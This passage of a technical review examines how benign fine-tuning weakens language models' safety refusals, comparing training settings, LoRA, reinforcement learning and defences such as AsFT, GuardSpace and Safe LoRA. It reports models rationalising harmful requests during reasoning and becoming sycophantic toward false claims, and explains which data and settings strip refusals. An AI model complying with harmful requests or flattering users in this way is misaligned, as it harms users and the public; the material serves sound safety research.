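Answer format has the best direct evidence, because He and colleagues changed it while keeping the questions the same. It also appears in the results of the other selection methods, as lists in the clusters and as short answers among the largest gradients. Both kinds of answer start with the content, without the opening that a chat model would normally write. One simple test would be to add an ordinary opening sentence to these answers and see whether they erode safety less. If they do, the position of the content matters more than lists or brevity as such.

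Gradient direction also predicts damage when the score includes both refusals and harmful answers. It separated more damaging from less damaging examples in Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K, though He and colleagues ranked the examples with only one model, Llama-2. The evidence for gradient size includes more recent models and training on several tasks in a row. Gradient size is a convenient filter for developers because it requires no harmful examples, but the filter may work largely because it removes short answers that the model predicts badly.

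Similarity to the original safety data has a smaller effect, and the effect of language varies between models. Neither is yet a reliable way to choose training data.

The selection studies compare the harm from different datasets but not how far each one moved the weights, which is their main omission. Distance alone isn't enough to erode safety. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added random changes to Tiny Aya that were as large as the fine-tuning update in every part of the model, the share of flagged Korean answers hardly changed, while the real update raised it by 14.1 points. But if two datasets move the weights in similar directions, the one that moves them further will do more damage. Hawkins and colleagues found that a larger shift in activations didn't reliably mean more harmful compliance, although activations are only an indirect guide to movement in the weights.

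Researchers could separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size by training on each selected dataset, rescaling the resulting updates to the same length, and then testing refusals. If list examples still did more damage than random ones, the direction of their updates would explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, the selection methods would mainly be finding data that moves the model further.

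## How learning rate, update size and training method change the damage

For a given dataset, the learning rate, batch size and number of passes largely determine how far the weights move from θ*. The training method, such as LoRA or reinforcement learning, also affects the direction in which they move.

### From settings to distance

The number of steps in a run is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. One pass over 14,400 examples from Dolly takes 900 steps with batches of 16 and about 56 with batches of 256. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each step, works like a larger batch.

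Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a weight usually moves by the learning rate or less. If all 7 billion weights of a model move by a learning rate of 0.00002, the step's length is 0.00002 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7. That is more than half the distance of 3.14 that Chen, Dong and colleagues measured for a whole run on Alpaca, so most steps in a run must be much shorter or largely cancel out.

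A lower learning rate shortens each step, but a developer who halves it and trains for twice as long may move the weights just as far from their original values. A low rate protects refusals only if the model can learn the task with a smaller total change to its weights.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked the weights during benign fine-tuning and found that safety fell as they drifted further toward "danger directions". The drift was cumulative, so more steps should generally mean more damage. In tests with 100 selected Dolly examples, Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. If the number of steps alone determined the damage, the smallest batches would have done the most harm, but harmfulness peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20. Studies also disagree about the effect of extra passes through the data. Fraser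 and colleagues point out that one earlier study found slightly less harm after five passes than after one, while another found that harm generally grew.

### Gentler settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that the training settings are to blame for the damage. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly with batches of 16 to 256, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and up to 20 accumulated batches per step. They measured safety by attack success rate (ASR), the share of AdvBench answers without a refusal phrase, and general chat quality by MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10. They gave the slower settings more passes over the data so that a low ASR would not simply mean that the model had learned less.

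| Data | Training | MT-Bench | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| Dolly | Best settings | 4.89 | 4.62% |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08% |

Better settings also lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a Phi-3 model. Kim and colleagues conclude that poor optimisation choices often cause the loss of safety, rather than an inherent trade-off.

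The results support "often", but they don't show that good settings remove the problem. An ASR of 13% or 18% on plain harmful requests is still high. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, better settings lowered Llama-2's ASR only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Its score on harmless requests from the same set fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so the tuned model may have become more cautious in general.

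MT-Bench is also a weak check on whether the model learned from the new data. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, benign fine-tuning lowered Llama-2's general answer quality, so a setting that barely changes the model could score well on both quality and safety. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured performance on the task itself. Cutting the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning from 0.0001 to 0.00001 made the models forget less, but they didn't reach the same task performance, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

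The choice of training data also affects the damage. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with 15,000 examples from ORCA, an instruction set with more detailed explanations, the attack success rate was 0% and the MT-Bench score was higher than with Dolly.

### The averaging puzzle

Weight averaging gave the lowest ASR in the table. During training, Kim and colleagues keep a second set of weights, which they update after each step t:

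θ_avg,t = m θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − m) θ_t

They argue that the average preserves safety knowledge from the original model. In their tests, m = 0.25 gave the best balance. With m = 0.4, the ASR fell to 0%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 3.29.

The printed formula doesn't explain such a large effect. If the average starts at θ*, the starting point's share in it after t steps is mᵗ. With m = 0.25, that share is 1.6% after three steps and about one in a million after ten, so the average trails the ordinary weights by only about a third of a step in a run of hundreds. If each new step starts from the average instead, the method multiplies every step by 1 − m = 0.75, which is the same as using a slightly lower learning rate. The gain may be real, but something other than the formula probably produces it.

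Kim and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with a higher ASR had generally moved further from the original. But their results confirm that distance alone doesn't explain the damage. The fine-tuned models in their plot moved no further than about 6, while random noise removed refusals only at a length of about 335 (a standard deviation of 0.004 in each of 7 billion weights). A penalty on large weight changes also did little, lowering the ASR on Dolly to 14.4% and leaving it unchanged on Alpaca, although a stronger penalty might have done more.

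### LoRA and flatness-seeking training

LoRA restricts the direction of an update by requiring the change to each weight matrix to have low rank. It doesn't limit the length of the update, and developers usually use a higher learning rate with LoRA than when they train all the weights. The low-rank restriction doesn't exclude the safety-sensitive directions either. Zhang and colleagues found most of a layer's safety gradient in 20 patterns, and a rank-32 LoRA update can include all of them.

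Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) is designed to steer training towards weights where the task loss is flat, meaning that it doesn't rise steeply nearby. At each step, ASAM moves the weights a short way uphill, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. A flat task loss doesn't imply a flat safety loss, so ASAM doesn't directly protect refusals.

Guo and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training of all the weights, using 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples and five passes over the data. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question.

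| Model | Training | ASR, 100 → 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 → 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (before: ASR 6.2%, MMLU 68.6%) | All weights | 75.4% → 71.2% | 55.0% → 28.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.2% → 65.3% |
| | ASAM | 63.3% → 68.5% | 59.6% → 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (before: ASR 7.3%, MMLU 74.3%) | All weights | 63.6% → 57.9% | 69.7% → 50.6% |
| | LoRA | 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.2% → 71.7% |
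| | ASAM | 32.7% → 60.3% | 73.3% → 61.9% |

With LoRA, both models were at least as safe after training on 100 examples as before, but after 5,000, Llama-3.1 complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues distinguish an early collapse, which LoRA and ASAM can soften, from drift that builds up more slowly and that neither prevents. A simpler explanation is that LoRA training on 100 examples hardly changed the model. Those runs took only about 20 steps, while the runs on 5,000 examples took nearly 800, and the table doesn't show how well any of the models learned from Alpaca.

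The settings also differed between methods. LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 32, while ordinary training used 0.00005 and batches of 20. ASAM also used 0.00005, but with batches of 10, so it took twice as many steps as ordinary training. The extra steps might partly explain its weak results.

LoRA's protection also varies with the starting model. In Guo and colleagues' two versions of Llama-3.1 with extra refusal training, LoRA training on 100 examples raised the ASR from 0% to 24.5% in one and 11.0% in the other. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA training on 1,600 examples made the standard model much more compliant.

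### Is safety unusually fragile?

Guo and colleagues argue that safety is much more fragile than other abilities, and they attribute this to damage to the routing from harmful content to refusals. But in their table, Llama-3.1 also lost much of its general ability. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and training all the weights on 100 examples removed 31% of the model's score above that level in only 25 steps. After 5,000 examples, the model scored 28.0%, and most developers would discard such a model whatever its ASR. These results fit Kim and colleagues' view that harsh training settings cause much of the reported erosion.

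General damage can't explain everything, though. The next table compares the loss of safe responses (those that don't count toward the ASR) with the loss of MMLU score above chance:

| Model and training | Share of safe responses lost | Share of above-chance MMLU score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, all weights, 100 examples | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights, 100 examples | 61% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 41% | 8% |

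Qwen2.5 lost almost as much safety as Llama-3.1 but far less knowledge. The LoRA run is even stronger evidence that refusals can fail without a general loss of ability, because Llama-3.1 kept nearly all of its MMLU score while the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

This still doesn't show that safety is uniquely fragile. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to answer requests directly, which competes with refusing, but it doesn't train the model to choose wrong answers in an exam. A fairer comparison would use another trained habit that also conflicts with the new data, such as asking a clarifying question before answering.

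### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model toward answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the answers come from the current version of the model, researchers call the data on-policy.

On-policy training can change a model less because it favours correct answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. If training removes only the wrong answers, the model uses style A 86% of the time and style B 14%, and its KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.7 = 0.36. If the model instead learns perfectly from a supervised dataset that contains only correct answers in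 style B, it is also always right, but the divergence is −log 0.1 = 2.3.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this pattern in *RL's Razor* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. At similar task performance, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities than the supervised ones, even without an explicit KL penalty. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task predicted the loss of earlier abilities with an R² of 0.71 (where 1 is a perfect fit).

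To find out why, the team tested two more training methods. The first trained only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, and preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. The second penalised wrong answers but used text from outside the model, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit came from training on the model's own answers (on-policy data), not from the penalties.

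In a small image-classification network, which allowed many more tests, KL divergence on the new task predicted damage with an R² of 0.96. Weight change scaled by a Fisher matrix for the old task reached only 0.58. This gives some reason to doubt theories that predict damage from a Fisher matrix at the starting point, though the small network's weights may have moved too far from that point for the approximation to hold.

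Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test refusals, but Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety tests when they measured forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. RL caused little forgetting on average, and in most cases it performed as well without a KL penalty. Supervised training on correct answers written by the original model caused more forgetting, but generating fresh answers before each pass reduced it substantially. The averages combine safety with maths and general knowledge, so they can't show whether the models still refused harmful requests.

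In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested safety directly with five sets of harmful requests. RL on maths or code lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25 points. They conclude that RL with automatically checkable rewards avoids the usual loss of safety.

The average makes RL look safer than it was for aligned models because it includes models that started without safety training. One of these fell from 62.6% harmful answers to 38.0% on the largest test set. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same 1,000 requests, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Two supervised models built from the same starting point did worse, at 27.5% and 50.3%, but other groups had trained them on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the training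 method alone.

Cho and colleagues also prove that RL leaves safety unchanged if, for a given prompt, safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn a reward. The proof describes the ideal outcome of RL on the training prompts. When a model trains on maths, those prompts include no harmful requests, but its answers to such requests can still change because all prompts share the same weights. The paper also gives a worst-case bound, but with the very weak KL penalty that the team used and a model that initially solves half of its problems, the bound allows the safety rate to change by up to 100 percentage points.

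### Benign reasoning training

The two supervised models in that comparison had learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which may itself weaken refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, trained on maths, code and puzzles. On 313 harmful requests, the reasoning models' ASR was 60% to 95%, compared with under 5% for the models they were trained from. Any answer graded at least 2 out of 5 for harmfulness appears to have counted as a successful attack, which is a strict threshold.

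In many cases, the models made up an excuse for the request while reasoning. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. The models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked to judge them. Yong and Bach also paused the reasoning at such an excuse and had the model rewrite the sentence without it. The original sentences shifted the activations toward compliance, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. But excuses accounted for only about 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so they can't be the sole cause.

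Yong and Bach report that two of the affected model families, UniReason and Nemotron, were trained to reason with RL alone. This is evidence against any general rule that RL preserves refusals. The strength of that evidence depends on how safe each model was immediately before RL, because a model that had already lost its refusals could keep complying without any new damage.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled study, found a smaller and less consistent effect. After the team trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-weight model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-weight one. The team could not reproduce the effect at 14 billion weights, or in Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B. But they counted the effect only when reasoning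 ability held up as safety fell, so a failure to reproduce it doesn't always mean that safety was intact. Gemma's safety results were mixed and its maths got worse. Ministral's reasoning deteriorated substantially, without a rise in harmful answers.

Zhu and colleagues looked for a link between reasoning and safety in the two affected models. In each layer, they found one direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect solutions and another that separates refusals from compliance. From the middle layers onward, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with a cosine of about −0.13, so improving reasoning could slightly weaken safety. In the 7-billion-weight model, training moved the activations away from refusal in every layer where the team expected the damage. In the smaller model, shifts toward and away from refusal nearly cancelled out, yet harmful answers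 increased by almost as much as in the larger model.

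## What anchoring methods show when tested

An anchoring method holds some property of an aligned model in place while the model learns a new task. It can limit how far or in which direction the weights move, how much the most sensitive weights change, or how much the model's answers to a set of safety prompts change. Each method therefore tests a claim about the geometry. If holding one quantity fixed preserves refusals and the model still learns the task, the damage to safety probably came from changes in that quantity.

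Any method that slows learning will also protect refusals. Halving an update cuts its Fisher penalty to a quarter, but reduces the task gain by only about half if that gain is proportional to the size of the update. A method's results are therefore evidence for its geometry only if it protects refusals better than a smaller ordinary update with the same task gain.

Many of the tests also mix harmful examples into the training data, often 10%, so they mainly measure resistance to poisoned data. Two comparisons include a run on clean data, both with Llama-2-7B-Chat and LoRA. Yang and colleagues used AGNEWS, a set of news stories to sort by topic. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, used GSM8K. The harm score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe:

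| Method | What it constrains | AGNEWS, harm / accuracy | GSM8K, harm / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 2.4% / 64.7% | 2.4% / 13.8% |
| Plain LoRA | Nothing | 2.4% / 82.9% | 8.8% / 24.6% |
| Lisa (better of two variants) | Distance | 2.4% / 82.4% | 14.4% / 20.0% |
| Safe LoRA | Direction, after training | 2.4% / 82.9% | 8.8% / 24.6% |
| AsFT | Direction, during training | 1.6% / 83.0% | 2.4% / 23.2% |
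| GuardSpace | Direction, during training | – | 2.8% / 26.0% |
| SafeInstr | Behaviour, with added safety examples | 1.6% / 83.9% | 5.2% / 20.5% |

These harm scores are all multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with a test set of 250 requests. If so, the differences on AGNEWS amount to two answers, and plain LoRA had not made the model less safe there. On GSM8K, plain LoRA gave about 22 unsafe answers and the two best methods gave 6 or 7.

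### Distance from the aligned weights

The simplest anchor adds a penalty for moving away from θ*:

L = L_task + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

A penalty on the squared distance from the original weights θ* has gradient 2λ(θ − θ*), so it pulls each weight back in proportion to how far it has moved, regardless of what that weight does. Kim and colleagues found that such a penalty did little to protect refusals.

Lisa alternates between training on the task and training on safety examples, and penalises movement away from the weights at the last switch. With 10% harmful data in GSM8K, it cut the harm score from 56.0% to 16.0%, but accuracy fell from 23.8% to 19.4%. On clean GSM8K, it did worse than plain LoRA on both measures.

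The earlier example with weights a and c shows why a distance penalty can fail. The shortest move sufficient to learn the task, (−0.08, 0.06), weakened refusals, while the longer move, (0, 0.167), did not affect them. The squared lengths of these moves are 0.010 and 0.028, so a distance penalty favours the harmful one.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a similar problem with using distance in activations as a measure. In a stress test, the researchers restored a model's harmful abilities while its activations drifted less than they do in benign learning, so a limit loose enough to allow benign learning would have let the harmful update through. Harmfulness also didn't rise steadily with drift. The paper proposes constraining only the model's final hidden states, the activations just before it chooses a token.

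So there is little support for the idea that the length of an update determines how much it damages safety. When a distance penalty does help, an obvious explanation is that the model learned less from the fine-tuning data.

### The direction of the update

Yang and colleagues designed AsFT to let the weights move along the alignment direction d, in which their landscape measurements had found the basin to be long, and to penalise all other movement:

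L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖², where C⊥ = I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, AsFT lowered the average harm score over four tasks from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised the average task score from 63.1 to 65.6. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, and accuracy fell only above that range.

The formula would give a real constraint on direction only if d had intermediate rank. If d is a single vector, C⊥ leaves out one dimension and penalises all the others. The harmful updates that the team measured had an average cosine of 0.00063 with d, so the penalty would exclude only 0.00063², or 0.0000004, of their squared length and would be almost identical to an ordinary distance penalty. If d is instead a layer's square matrix of weight differences with full rank, d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ is the identity and the penalty is always zero.

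As a control, the team penalised movement along d instead, and harm stayed high at every value of λ. They take this as evidence that direction matters. But if d is a single vector, this penalty restricts only one dimension out of billions, so it should have almost no effect under any theory. An ordinary distance penalty with the same λ would be a better comparison.

Another AsFT experiment supports the same conclusion. It tested a variant for cases where the unaligned model isn't public, which uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. Across five dataset sizes, the average harm score was 14.8% with plain fine-tuning, 9.0% with this variant and 3.2% with standard AsFT, at nearly equal accuracy. Penalizing known harmful directions protected the model less than penalizing nearly all directions, so part of AsFT's benefit may come from limiting weight changes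 in general.

Safe LoRA uses the same difference between aligned and unaligned weights, but acts after training. It compares each layer's update with its projection onto the alignment subspace, and replaces the update with the projection if the two are too dissimilar. In both clean runs in the table, its results match those of plain LoRA exactly, so it probably didn't replace any updates.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether Safe LoRA protects models only by making them learn less. They trained four models on benign tasks with several LoRA settings. For Safe LoRA, they then picked both the safest checkpoint and the most accurate one, and compared these with the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint. On GSM8K, accuracy and harm were:

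| Model | Before | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% / 9.4% | 35.8% / 11.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% | 32.7% / 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 78.1% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 71.0% / 5.1% | 81.6% / 5.9% |

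The safest Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint kept only 17% of plain LoRA's accuracy gain, so it may be safe mostly because it learned little. The most accurate checkpoint kept 97% of the gain and still had less than half the harm of plain LoRA, a reduction that less learning can't explain.

Safe LoRA is unreliable on other tasks, though. Across all 16 pairs of model and task, its most accurate checkpoint was more than a point safer than plain LoRA in ten cases, more than a point less safe in four, and about the same in two. Two of the largest improvements were in Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, where incoherent answers had inflated plain LoRA's harm score.

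### Keeping a layer's output on harmful prompts fixed

GuardSpace gives the best evidence that a well-chosen projection can protect refusals. Zhang and colleagues run the aligned model on 520 harmful prompts and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They compute XXᵀ, keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of Q̂, and set P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ. This projection removes anything that resembles the recorded inputs, so PX = 0. During fine-tuning, the layer uses the weights W′ + BAP, and therefore

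(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

for any A and B. The layer's output on those prompts stays the same however far A and B move. If every trained layer has such a projection, each layer also passes unchanged inputs to the next one. The result doesn't rely on a small update or a stable Fisher matrix, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed projection in weight space.

GuardSpace also changes where the LoRA matrices start. Instead of starting from zero, they take over the 128 components of each weight matrix that contribute least to its output on harmful prompts. The team tested the two parts separately by training Llama-2 on GSM8K with 10% harmful data:

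| LoRA matrices start from | Projection | Harm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Least safety-relevant components | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Least safety-relevant components | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provided nearly all the protection, with little or no loss of accuracy. On clean GSM8K, the full method also led to less harm and slightly higher accuracy than plain LoRA. This supports the claim that a model can learn a task through inputs that harmful prompts hardly use. It doesn't contradict the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, because they looked for a separate safety subspace among weight updates rather than among the inputs to each layer.

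The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Most of Llama-2's layers take 4,096-dimensional inputs, and 520 prompts of 20 tokens would supply 10,400 input vectors. Unless many of these were redundant, no eigenvalue would be exactly zero, and the method would have to treat small ones as zero. The protection also has to carry over to new requests. The harm score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than 220.

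If the recorded inputs come only from the prompts, the guarantee covers only the choice of an answer's first token. That could still preserve most refusals, because shallow alignment depends heavily on the opening words. But GuardSpace would then work by preserving behaviour on a sample of prompts, using the geometry to do so.

### Removing the conflict from each gradient

Other methods correct the gradient at every step. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) checks whether the task gradient g_task and the safety gradient g_safety have a negative dot product. If they do, it removes the conflicting part:

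g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safety / ‖g_safety‖²) g_safety

In the earlier example with g_task = (0.1, 1) and g_safety = (−1, −0.01), this gives about (−0.01, 0.999). The new gradient has no first-order effect on the safety loss and is still close to the task gradient.

*Gradient Surgery* then adds ρg_safety, so the model also gets some safety training at every step. That training could restore refusals even if removing the conflict did nothing, so a fair test would compare the method with ρg_safety alone.

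In their 2026 paper on the shape of safety gradients, Zhang and colleagues instead remove the parts of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace. They report that this preserves task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even after long fine-tuning. Such success would support their finding that task and safety gradients conflict in a few directions, but it would not show whether the same directions matter late in training, when the gradients have changed.

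The same idea can protect general ability during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect gradients on small sets of general-purpose data, build an orthonormal basis U for them, and replace each safety gradient g with g − U(Uᵀg). They recompute U at regular intervals because the gradients change. After supervised safety training followed by preference training, the average gain over safety and ability tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Safety and other abilities therefore seem to interfere with each other, and removing the interference helps in both directions. Sun and colleagues call the protection first-order and don't claim that interference explains all the lost ability.

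### Behaviour on safety data

A developer can also anchor what the model does, without a theory about which weights matter. One option is to mix safety examples into the training data, which gives the loss L_task + μL_safety. Another is to penalise changes in the model's answers to a set of safety prompts:

L = L_task + β × E[KL(π_θ* ‖ π_θ)],

where the average runs over those prompts.

Each mixed-in example has one correct answer, and its loss keeps falling until the model gives that answer with near certainty. A model can do this by memorising a few hundred answers. The KL penalty, by contrast, is lowest when the model spreads its probability over possible answers as the aligned model did, so the penalty increases if the model becomes more certain of one answer than the aligned model was.

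SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, kept 62% of plain LoRA's accuracy gain on clean GSM8K and 44% of its rise in harm. Shrinking the LoRA update to 62% of its length would reduce the Fisher cost to 38%. Harm scores don't have to follow the Fisher cost, but SafeInstr's smaller rise in harm could be explained by less learning. AsFT kept 87% of the gain with no rise in harm, and GuardSpace exceeded the full gain with almost no rise in harm, so by this rough measure both did better than shrinking the update alone.

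*Unforgotten Safety* adapts a related method, learning without forgetting, which keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on the new task's data close to those of the aligned model. This requires no safety examples, but it doesn't directly constrain answers to harmful requests.

### Seven methods on one trade-off curve

A single pair of safety and task scores can make a cautious method look better than it is. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues therefore varied the strength of most of their methods and plotted how much alignment each one preserved against how much the model learned. They compared mixed-in data, a KL penalty, a penalty on changes in activations, gradient projection, Safe LoRA, a method that keeps LoRA updates for different tasks perpendicular, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

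In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to give such advice on medical questions but remain aligned elsewhere, and they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect that alignment. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on broad questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between alignment and task performance, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods.

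The second experiment used maths data in which every answer was correct. Gemma-2-2B learned to find greatest common divisors, either by solving problems or by confirming a user's solution. The user's solution was always right, so the model always agreed. Its maths improved, but it also became more likely to confirm false statements about maths, capital cities and medicine when it knew the right answer.

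To prevent this, the team used examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of learning and resistance to flattery, and the KL and activation penalties also did well. However, results varied widely across the six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

Both experiments showed that a model can behave well on the safety examples and lose the same behaviour elsewhere. To see how, suppose the log-odds of refusing are 2.2 + 10a for the safety prompts and 2.2 + 10a + 10b for other harmful requests, and fine-tuning on the task lowers b. A KL penalty on the safety prompts can hold a at zero, but it does not constrain b, which has no effect on those prompts. When b reaches −0.22, the model still refuses 90% of the safety prompts but only 50% of the other requests.

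Azarbal and colleagues studied the effect in a toy task. They taught Gemma-2-2B to name a colour given a point and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. They then fine-tuned it to swap the colours in the positive-emotion category only, and its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

Adding 20 examples with one food word restored the right answer for that word but not for other foods. Using five words from one category helped more and sometimes protected other categories too. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are most like the category that had changed. Similarly, in the maths experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented flattery on that topic. The behaviour closest to the new task seems to need its own safety examples.

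These results apply only partly to benign fine-tuning. The medical data train the model to give harmful answers, so learning the task conflicts directly with staying aligned, and the trade-off should be steeper than for ordinary instructions. Neither experiment measured refusals. Overfitting to a small safety set should also occur in benign fine-tuning, because it does not depend on harmful training data. A KL penalty is also a sensible baseline for new methods.

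When a behavioural anchor succeeds, it shows that the model could learn the task well without changing its answers to the safety prompts. This is weak evidence about which directions caused the damage in plain fine-tuning. The anchor may also have worked by adding safety training, especially if it mixes safety data into the fine-tuning set, in which case the model may learn new refusals or refuse too much.

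### Curvature as a penalty

A Fisher-weighted penalty limits movement most where the model's outputs are most sensitive:

L = L_task + ½λ ΔθᵀFΔθ

In the example with weights a and c, F is 9 along a and zero along c. The Fisher penalty is therefore 0.029 for the short move (−0.08, 0.06) and zero for the longer, safe move (0, 0.167). The distance penalty, by contrast, was lower for the short move.

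In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) split each LoRA update into ΔW_A, the part along the leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix, and the remainder, ΔW_T. They add λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² to the task loss, along with terms that stabilise ΔW_T and discourage overlap between the two parts. They tested the method on Llama 3 with 5,000 unsafe prompts. Fine-tuning on summaries with plain LoRA lowered the refusal rate from 91.3% to 71.4%, while their method left it at 92.3%. Summaries were about as good as with plain LoRA, and scores on a set of language tests were less than 0.4 points lower.

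These results are weak evidence about safety curvature, because Das and colleagues compute F from the gradients of the task loss, not from safety data. The penalty therefore restricts movement along directions that matter to the new task. Some of these directions may also control refusals, and the team found that moving along them made the model refuse less. But such a penalty should also slow learning, and it is unclear why it didn't.

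It is also unclear how much the Fisher term contributes. Removing it raised the loss of alignment by about 17%. The term accounted for most of the benefit if that figure means percentage points, but the other terms did if it means a relative increase. The paper's summary also gives the reduction in lost alignment as "up to 50%", although the refusal rates show no loss.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method from research on forgetting, gives each weight its own importance, which amounts to keeping only the diagonal of F. In the earlier example, tiny changes to 10,000 weights together lowered the log-odds of refusing by 2.2. With λ = 1, the full Fisher penalty for these changes is 0.22, but the diagonal version is only 0.00002 because it penalizes each change separately and leaves out their combined effect.

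Even a full Fisher penalty can be too weak for a very confident model, because it underestimates the true KL. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate falls from 99.9% to 50%, a KL penalty would be about 29 times as large as the Fisher penalty at the same setting. This may be one reason penalties on outputs often work better than penalties on weights.

### Defences that make benign erosion worse

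Most defences target harmful training data, and some rely on it. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, tested several defences on benign medical and financial data. The model's attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

| Training | ASR, medical data | ASR, financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
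| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine made the model comply with almost every harmful request. It trains a model to withstand small disturbances to its embeddings, which it chooses using the gradient of the training loss. When the data includes harmful examples, that gradient can indicate how harmful training would shift the model. According to the paper, on benign data the disturbances push the model towards harmful behaviour instead. SAP, from *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), depends on a probe trained on harmful examples. On benign data the probe never activates, and the method's adjustments point in arbitrary directions.

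Timing may partly explain Vaccine's 99%. Yang and colleagues class Vaccine and RepNoise as defences for the safety-training stage, meant to make a model more robust before anyone fine-tunes it. If the team applied Vaccine during benign fine-tuning, as their description suggests, they used it at a stage it wasn't designed for. Still, developers can't assume that a defence against poisoned data is harmless on clean data.

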